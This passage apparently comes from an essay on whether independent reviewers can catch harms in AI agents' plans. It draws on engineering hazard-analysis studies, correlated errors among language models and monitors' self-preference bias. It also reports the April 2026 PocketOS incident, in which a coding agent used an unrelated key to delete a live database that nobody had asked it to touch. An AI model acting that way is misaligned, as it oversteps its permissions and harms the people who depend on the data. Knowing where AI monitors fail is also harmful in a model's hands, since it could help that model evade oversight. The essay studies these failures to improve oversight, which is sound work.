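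### Dividing the system into parts

Drexler's model gives planning and criticism to different systems. In 2022, Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to dividing AI into separate services. If every part is too limited to be dangerous, he expects the whole to lack the intelligence that difficult projects need. If one part is intelligent enough, the entire problem of making an AI safe still has to be solved for that part. He was answering an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals he discussed.

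The first half of the objection doesn't apply to Drexler's open agency model, which allows very capable systems in every role. The second half is more serious, because the planner in an open agency could be as hard to understand as any single agent. Dividing the work prevents the planner from acting alone, but this helps only if the other parts can recognise a harmful plan. Soares's objection therefore raises the same problem as Yudkowsky's.

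An obvious remedy is a reviewer as competent as the planner. Soares discussed a similar proposal to train a second system that reports what the first one knows, including whether it is considering deception. He expects AI systems to become much more capable quite suddenly. If the second system doesn't keep up, it will stop understanding the first one's concepts just when this matters most. If it does keep up, people will need a way to ensure that it still reports honestly.

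However, people may not have to trust the second system completely. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of software bugs. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a language model points to a line and an input that might cause trouble, they can judge much more easily whether the bug is real. They could still check the model's report even if it were better than them at finding bugs, or even dishonest.

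Leike summarises this as evaluation being easier than generation. In the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth's best guess is that his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, stem from a similar belief, that checking solutions is generally easy, which Christiano holds and Wentworth does not.

Whether review fails when the planner outstrips the reviewers seems to depend on what the reviewers have to check. It is often easy to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out, but it can be very hard to find out whether there are any. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the mistake, even though every step was on the page. Hazard analysis consists mostly of finding out whether there are flaws. People who don't trust a competent AI reviewer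 can therefore still benefit when it reports a specific, testable danger, because they can check the claim themselves, but they have little reason to be reassured when it reports none.

### How far the comparison with engineering holds

Engineering reviewers usually have two advantages. They can follow the design, because most of its parts are familiar and the designer can explain the rest. Physical law also limits what the design can do. A pump can't deliver more than its motor and pipework allow, and a reactor can't give off more heat than its contents can produce. An engineer can use such limits to estimate the worst case without predicting exactly how an accident would happen.

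Both advantages carry over fairly well to ordinary AI plans. An agent's plan to tidy a server or change a database mostly uses documented commands that a reviewer can look up. Permissions limit what the agent can do, partly as physical law limits what an engineering design can do. An agent that can only read files can't delete them unless the access controls have a flaw. But reviewers can still miss a flaw in a plan that is easy to follow in principle, as happened with the fault rule in Kletz's reactor.

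Novel plans are harder to review. Yudkowsky later used the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the drawings were complete and honest, these people wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because the machine relies on facts about gases that they didn't know. Physical law limited the air conditioner and the evolved oscillator as strictly as it limits a pump, but reviewers can use a limit only if they know about it. Engineers facing unfamiliar chemistry can measure it in a laboratory first, but neither laboratory tests nor physical limits would help much with a plan that works by changing what millions of people believe.

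Reviewers could keep the engineering advantages by accepting only plans in fields where people have a model they can check. A commenter on Armstrong's essay described an extreme version, in which a system receives mathematical axioms and a statement, looks for a proof, and returns to its original state after each run. A simple program could check the proof, as in guaranteed safe AI. Another commenter replied that the system would be useful only to the extent that people gave it knowledge of the outside world, and that detailed knowledge about humans could make it dangerous.

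This is the most secure reply where it applies, but it leaves out many of the plans people would want AI for, such as running a company or treating an illness. Soares also objects that restricted systems would not stop other developers from building unrestricted ones, which he expects to become dangerous first.

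## How many hazards independent analyses find

Independent hazard analysis is worth copying for AI only if it works reasonably well in engineering. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving separate teams the same system and comparing their lists of hazards, or by checking a list against things that actually went wrong. Comparing teams' lists measures repeatability, while checking a list against real failures gives some idea of completeness. Neither test shows what fraction of hazards an analysis misses, because nobody has the full list of hazards for a real plant or hospital.

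### Two hospital teams

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, followed up an experiment they had started in 2009. They had recruited staff at two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust, and each team had carried out its own FMEA of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, gives these figures for how the two analyses compared:

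| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In both analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The two teams named about 83 different failures between them, and each found about 60% of these. They also disagreed about which five were the most serious. Both teams understood the process, since they identified the same main steps as a researcher who shadowed staff on the wards. But they imagined different things going wrong at each step.

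The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches can also give a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of failures on both gives a total of about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147, so each team would have found about a third of them. This assumes that every failure was equally likely to be noticed and that the teams worked independently, and both assumptions are doubtful. The true total is higher if some failures are obvious to everyone, and lower if the teams sometimes described the same failure in two ways. Many of the failures that only one team listed may also have been unimportant.

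Even people who share a list of failures can score them differently. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and radiation therapists scored the same failures, and their detection scores differed significantly for 44% of them. The physicists generally gave worse scores, perhaps because they had designed many of the department's checks and knew what those checks didn't cover.

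Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) concluded in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?* that hospitals shouldn't use FMEA to rank failures, but that mapping a process as a team seemed valuable.

### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Chemical safety has had larger tests. One European exercise compared risk assessments of an ammonia store to find out how big the uncertainties were and where they came from, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a later exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, from organisations including a regulator, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes, analysed another ammonia storage plant. They all had the same documents, a chance to visit the site and the answers to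 one another's questions.

The teams looked for hazards in different ways, including HAZOP, checklists and diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. Their lists differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy engineering practice, although ammonia storage is a familiar technology whose main danger, a large leak, is easy to guess. The comparison also couldn't have revealed a hazard that all seven teams missed.

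They agreed much less about how often accidents would happen. These are the highest and lowest estimates for some of the events that the teams had in common:

| Event | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years |
| A ten-inch pipe breaks | Once in 2,500 years | Once in 50 million years |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years |
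| One of ten pressurised tanks breaks | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 2 million years |

Some of this disagreement came from basic choices about what to count. For the ten-inch pipe, the teams used lengths between 10 and 900 metres, and only some allowed for the pipe being empty most of the year. The project's closing summary gives a spread of only about sixfold for this pipe, so most of the original disagreement probably came from different assumptions about the pipe itself. For the truck arm, the spread in the summary is still about 14,000-fold. The teams had considered different causes of failure and taken their failure rates from different databases.

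The teams also disagreed about the consequences. One team calculated that if a pressurised tank broke in unfavourable weather, the ammonia could kill people up to 570 metres away. Another calculated 3,800 metres. A town planner keeping houses out of the lethal zone would have drawn very different maps depending on which team they had hired. A reviewer of AI plans that blocks anything above a fixed level of risk, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would have the same problem if its estimates varied this much.

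The teams agreed more closely on how the events ranked. The six teams that estimated probabilities agreed that the sudden rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely of the shared events, and four of them ranked the ship arm event as the most likely. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen. It placed the tank rupture among the most likely events because only one or two things had to go wrong. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that this method ignores how good each barrier is.

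Asking each team how sure it was would not have solved the problem. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on systems reliability in which each team's stated error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams.

### Checking the lists against real incidents

Shebl and colleagues also compared the two hospital FMEAs with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. Of the 22 reports within the scope of the analyses, 13 described a type of failure the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were about patients who didn't get a dose at all. This was the most common kind of report, and neither team had thought of it.

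A HAZOP team would have been unlikely to miss it, since applying the guide word "no" to the step "give the dose" produces an omitted dose. So the result is better evidence of what people forget when they rely on memory than of how hazard analysis performs in general. The teams could also have read the incident reports beforehand, which seems an easy improvement.

The 59% that the teams caught isn't a completeness rate, because twenty-two reports is a small sample and staff can report only failures they notice. The comparison also doesn't show whether the teams would have anticipated a rare disaster, since everyone who filed a relevant report had rated the harm as minor or absent. The teams, however, gave most of the same failures severity scores between five and seven out of ten. Shebl and colleagues think the teams may have been imagining the worst case.

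Accident investigations cover the disasters, but they have a different bias because they only examine cases where something went wrong. According to *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, a set of slides for process safety engineers, the US Chemical Safety Board routinely finds inadequate hazard analysis among the root causes of the chemical accidents it investigates. The slides also say that teams often overlook important scenarios, and often underestimate a risk because they don't follow its consequences far enough.

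The Board investigates plants that have had accidents, so its findings can show that a hazard analysis didn't prevent a disaster, but not how many disasters other analyses prevented. To calculate a miss rate, someone would also need to count the hazards that teams found and removed, which cause no accidents for the Board to investigate.

### Language models as analysts

An AI reviewer would have to do this work itself, and researchers have been testing language models on it since at least 2023. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an early test by Diemert and Weber in which 64% of a model's answers contained useful information. Models have changed a great deal since then, and an answer with useful information can still omit the most important hazard.

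Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the piping and instrumentation diagram of a plant and had them produce complete HAZOP worksheets. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would have been valid. HAZOP worksheets repeat the same few phrases, which probably explains how a wrong scenario can score well for similarity. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards.

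Results for STPA are similar. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and Sujan found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced without help. According to Siddique, another group found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

Combinations of conditions seem to be especially hard. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models readings from safety sensors. When one reading was above its limit, the models were almost always right. When several readings were high but each was within its limit, they gave no precautionary warning, and most of their scores were close to zero. Kletz's reactor overheated because of such a combination, a false signal at a bad moment. But Iqbal's models included GPT-4o and the small Llama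 3.1 8B, so newer ones may do better.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much better data. It collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified engineers had done for real car projects, and used 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The situation varied between cases, such as the road, the weather, the speeds and who was nearby.

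Each model first had to describe the hazardous event and who was in danger, then rate the risk under ISO 26262. The standard has engineers rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). A table converts the three ratings into a class. The classes run from QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, through A, B and C to D, the most demanding.

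The models were poor at this. GPT-5.5 had the best score for the final class, 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common classes equally, and it chose the right class 41.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules for comparison. Their rule for controllability was based only on whether the car had a driver and whether the other road user was within a safe distance, and it beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

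The most worrying mistake for a reviewer is to recognise a danger and then decide that it needs no special treatment. The models did this in 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had put in class A, B or C, and in 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first. This is surprising because written reasoning usually helps language models, and it means that a more detailed explanation doesn't necessarily indicate a safer verdict.

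Wu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them. Their results only partly support this. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for reproducing the engineers' chain of events was 0.20 out of 1.

### Marking against an incomplete answer key

Low scores like that one may be partly due to the marking. In one SAFARI example, the engineers' answer has the car going downhill, and Wu and colleagues fault the model for leaving out details of the road. But the scenario as they print it doesn't mention a slope. A human engineer who hadn't been in the original workshop might have lost the same marks.

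Expert lists can also have gaps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a test in which a model matched hazards with the losses they could lead to, and its answers were graded against examples from the official STPA handbook. Some of the model's apparent mistakes turned out to be correct. For a radiation therapy machine, for example, the handbook didn't connect the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss of injuring a patient or bystander.

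Some researchers instead use past accidents as the answer key. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) gave a model's scenarios high scores if they resembled voluntarily reported incidents. The paper acknowledges that a plausible scenario may never have happened, and that catastrophes are under-represented in the reports. A test like this would penalise a model for warning about a kind of accident that had not happened before.

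The engineers who checked the SAFARI cases were reviewing existing answers, and they agreed with each other about 90% of the time. That seems far better than the overlap between the hospital teams, but those teams had to produce their answers from scratch, as does a reviewer who has to work out what an AI's plan might damage.

### When people work with a model

A model would often write a first draft for people to correct. Some commercial tools already do this. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024) looked at 18 HAZOP programs in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* and found two that used AI. One of these filled in a HAZOP table before the team met, and its users complained of invented and inaccurate content. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a more careful process, in which an engineer must approve the system description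 before the model suggests hazards, and then edits the suggestions.

Siddique argues that a draft can leave people worse off than if they had started from nothing. A reviewer who sees the model's list first may think mostly of similar hazards, spend most of the time checking what is already there, and doubt any finding that the model didn't have. Managers may also shorten the study because the draft appeared so quickly. Siddique's formula for the share of hazards that the model and one reviewer find between them comes down to:

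*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *p*

Here *a* is the share of hazards the model finds alone, *p* is the share the person would find alone, and *r* is the fraction of the person's ability that remains after seeing the draft. Siddique's example sets *a* to 65% and *p* to 85%. The four effects each leave 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of the person's ability, which multiply to an *r* of about 10%. The pair then finds 68% of the hazards, well below the 85% the person would have found alone.

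These numbers are guesses, as Siddique says, and the conclusion depends on them. If *r* were 100%, the pair would find 95%. With the same *a* and *p*, the draft does harm only if *r* is below about 67%. For the draft to be harmless at an *r* of 10%, Siddique says the model would have to find 74%, but the formula gives about 84%.

Some evidence from outside engineering supports the general worry. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Hazard analysis may often be such a task. On the other hand, *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which tried several ways of combining people with ChatGPT in an STPA, concluded that a well-designed combination could outperform human experts, although ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone.

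One way to avoid the problem is for people to do their analysis first and then ask a model what they missed. Using the same invented figures, Siddique calculates that this would find 90% of hazards. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) did something similar for radiotherapy planning software in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. Experts had already done two FMEAs of the software, the larger listing 290 possible failures. Staff who knew the software then questioned four language models however they liked and got 190 suggested failures. The team removed 44 that were vague or irrelevant and 67 duplicates, which left 79 that weren't in the earlier analyses.

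Most of the 79 were minor. Only three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold from an earlier study. The highest number was for staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. An earlier FMEA had also listed a missed quality check, but Nair and colleagues count theirs as new because the cause is different. Users at two South African hospitals agreed that such complacency was possible, though they had safeguards against it.

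The team scored the failures without discussing the models' scores, which avoids some of the effects that Siddique describes. The models' scores were much higher, with an average risk priority number of 110 against the team's 36. Models don't always exaggerate risks, so people can't correct for the difference just by lowering the models' scores. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than senior human specialists did.

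Nair and colleagues had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the models. A new team of people might also have added to the list. In the hospital experiment, two teams working without AI each found about 33 failures that the other missed.

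## Whether reviewers share the planner's blind spots

A second analysis is useful when it finds failures the first one missed, and each hospital team found some that the other had missed. If both teams had overlooked the same failures, the second analysis would have added nothing, however careful it was. Likewise, the value of a reviewer of AI plans depends on how many harms it misses and on whether the planner missed the same ones.

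### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose that, of all the harms a planner's plans could cause, the planner misses a share *p* and a reviewer would miss a share *q*. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a share *p* × *q*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, both miss 2% of the harms, or 20 in every 1,000.

If their mistakes are related, the share that both miss is:

*pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

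Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of misses. It is zero if they are independent and positive if the planner and reviewer tend to miss the same things. In this example the square root comes to 0.12, which gives these results:

| Correlation | Harms in 1,000 that both miss | Share of the planner's misses that the reviewer also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50% |
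| 0.5 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 100% |

The planner misses 100 harms, so the planner and reviewer can't both miss more than 100. As the correlation rises, the joint miss rate approaches the smaller of *p* and *q*. In the last row, the reviewer still catches 80% of all harms, but none of those the planner missed.

A well-meaning planner that notices a harm will usually change the plan, so the reviewer mostly sees harms that the planner missed. In every row of the table, this reviewer would miss 20% of a general collection of harms, so testing it on such a collection wouldn't show which row applied. The correlation between the planner's misses and the reviewer's matters less when the planner recognises a danger and goes ahead anyway.

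Two reviewers can make related mistakes without ever communicating, because some harms are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all harms are obvious to everybody, and each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of missing any of the rest. Each then misses 20% of all harms. If their misses were independent across all harms, both would miss 4%, but in this case both miss 8%. Their misses can also be negatively correlated, if each reviewer is good at spotting what the other tends to miss. HAZOP teams presumably hope for something like this when they include both a chemist and a control engineer.

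### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output, on the theory that different programmers will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), before Leveson devised STPA. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. The researchers ran each program on the same million randomly generated cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference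 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in the programmers' understanding. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot about 180°. This mistake made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults either, since in the preliminary analysis every common fault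 involved programs from both.

Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some critics had misdescribed it. Later experiments also found varying degrees of shared failure, as Shape of Code notes.

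*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification with 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Across a million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed in exactly the same cases. Many of the faulty programs used the wrong circle when checking whether three points would fit inside one of a given size.

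Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. But one very bad program caused over half of all the failures by individual programs, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because at least two of their programs shared a mistake.

These experiments show that separate authors and good test results are not enough to establish independence, though they cover only one problem, and writing a program is different from reviewing a plan. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates people want from life-critical software. A developer of AI reviewers would face a milder version of this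 problem. The developer would need tens of thousands of harmful plans to check a claim that two reviewers, each with a 1% miss rate, together miss only one harmful plan in 10,000.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Different companies' language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Chance is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models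 agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

Newer models also tend to err on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times its usual error rate and worse than guessing at random.

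These figures imply that two of the three judges were both wrong on about 5% of questions, compared with the 0.7% expected if their errors were independent. The errors of smaller open-weight models were much less correlated, at 0.20, but each model was wrong 34% of the time, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16% of questions. More capable models can therefore make more similar errors and still both be wrong less often, but adding the second model then helps less.

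Part of this correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for the leading models, the average correlation between those models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. Shared difficulty is still a problem for review, because the planner and the reviewer may both miss a harm that is hard to see.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts a number of related votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

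number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which those people disagreed.

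A hazard review can let a single objection stop a plan, rather than requiring a majority vote. On 95% of the questions, at least one of Kohli's nine judges was right, while the best single judge was right on 72%. But all nine were right on only 29%, so if every objection counted, a judge would often have objected wrongly.

Forecasting is closer to hazard analysis, because it means predicting what will happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is large, though some of it could be due to different questions, since the human figures come from earlier research.

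### When a model judges its own work

Models also tend to rate their own work too highly, which is a problem when a model reviews its own plan. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested models as monitors of code and of actions taken with tools. The monitors missed more risky actions when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Simply telling a monitor that it had written the action did not have this effect. Developers can therefore avoid this particular bias by starting a new conversation for each review. They should also distrust tests that use only ready-made examples, since these make a monitor look better than it will be at reviewing its own actions.

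A new conversation doesn't remove every form of self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding authors' names from a reviewer would do little good. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even in models that marked answers against a detailed list of requirements, especially when they recognised an answer as their own.

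Some earlier studies probably overestimated this bias. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that writes better answers than its competitors should prefer its own. The medical study partly avoids this objection by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer.

A model can also fail to find its own mistakes because they are hard to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on checking difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own work than in work by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, which favouritism towards its own work can't explain. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' answers. This supports the view that a planner can make mistakes its reviewers aren't capable of finding, although using a reviewer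 from another company would not have solved the problem here.

### What a different model family gains

The usual remedy for shared blind spots is a reviewer from a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They estimated how much a model's accuracy would improve if it kept trying until a second model, the checker, accepted its answer. The estimated improvement was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family.

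This seems to conflict with what Hossain and colleagues found. Among their leading models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for models from the same company, Google. On a second set of questions, about safety, the average correlation was higher between companies than within Google.

Lu and colleagues had models check answers that those models or related ones might have written, so favouritism could affect the results. Hossain and colleagues had models judge existing answers, and mostly measured what the models failed to notice. Using a reviewer from a different model family therefore probably does more to remove bias towards the planner's work than to fill gaps in knowledge that both models share. Lu and colleagues also used older, smaller models, which may have differed from each other more than today's leading models do.

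Using a reviewer from a different model family still seems sensible because it costs little. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one offers more variety, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, but a reviewer that is wrong a third of the time would also block many harmless plans. Developers could also use reviewers that aren't language models. A short program that blocks the deletion of any file without a backup has many limitations, but they have little to do with what a language model learned in training.

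### The Boeing 737 MAX

A reviewer can also inherit a blind spot from the planner's description of the plan. Boeing developed the 737 MAX with new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was central to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

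The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved the aircraft. It was separate from Boeing and had the authority to refuse. But JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions, concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function". This and its limited involvement left the FAA unable to assess Boeing's work on MCAS independently. Boeing's description didn't fully explain when the system would activate or how strongly it could push the nose down.

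Boeing first intended MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but later extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. JATR found that Boeing didn't consistently update its hazard assessment to match. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that considered pilot training didn't fully know about the system.

Other kinds of independence were weak too. The FAA had delegated many approvals to Boeing employees, and JATR heard of signs that some of them were under undue pressure. But even without such pressure, a regulator would have struggled to assess a function it didn't know enough about. A reviewer who relies on the designer's description will tend to miss whatever the designer left out, which raises the correlation between their misses towards its maximum.

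The reviewer of an AI plan therefore needs the complete and current plan, including the actual commands, files and permissions, and not only the planner's summary. If the plan changes after approval, the reviewer should look at the whole plan again, because checking just the change may not be enough. JATR thought the FAA's process for modified aircraft dealt well with separate changes but not with their cumulative effects. Suppose an agent has permission to delete old files from a test folder, then asks to add a second folder, and later asks to lower the age limit. Each request may look minor, but together they could allow it to delete last month's accounts.

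After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA set up a board of independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### The Nimrod safety case

The RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, when fuel touched something hot. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

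Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the inquiry calls the Nimrod safety case "riddled with errors" and says it "missed the key dangers". According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the inquiry blamed significant failures by BAE, the Ministry of Defence's team and QinetiQ, the adviser. The Ministry's team had not read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise checked its work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces these criticisms and the inquiry's finding that the team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

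On paper, this arrangement was more independent than many engineering reviews, since the adviser and the analysts worked for different companies, but that independence is no use if the adviser doesn't do the checking. A reviewer who approves everything has a miss rate of 100%, so the share of harms that both miss equals *p*, the planner's own miss rate, whatever the reviewer's knowledge or incentives.

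An AI reviewer that approves every plan can look much like a good reviewer checking a careful planner's work. People who depend on an AI reviewer should regularly test it by slipping in plans they know to be harmful. A reviewer that misses 20% of harmful plans would stop about eight out of ten, while one that approves everything would stop none. The test should include real plans whose harm the planner overlooked. Otherwise, a reviewer with the same blind spots as the planner could pass easily.

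## What a reviewer must know about the world and what it costs

A reviewer that shares none of the planner's blind spots still needs to know the facts that make a plan dangerous. Working through a single plan shows how many such facts there can be and who has them. An accident in April 2026 is a good model for such a plan.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Car rental firms use software from PocketOS, a small company, for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The deletion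 took about nine seconds and removed the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described what happened in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent had looked for a digital key that would let it send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this key to manage its web addresses. The agent used it to send one command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

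PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On the Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the missing data.

The two companies agree about the key, the command and the lack of any delay, but they disagree about some other details. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that the easiest route produced one with access to everything in the account. Crane also thought the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, while Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable. The agent's written confession that it guessed is weak evidence of why it acted because, as Live Science points out, such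 text comes from patterns in the training data and the conversation.

### A HAZOP of a four-step plan

The real agent was fixing a login problem and doesn't seem to have proposed a plan to anyone. Suppose instead that a user asks an agent to free some storage in the test environment, and it proposes these steps:

1. Choose the largest volume in the test environment that nothing is using.
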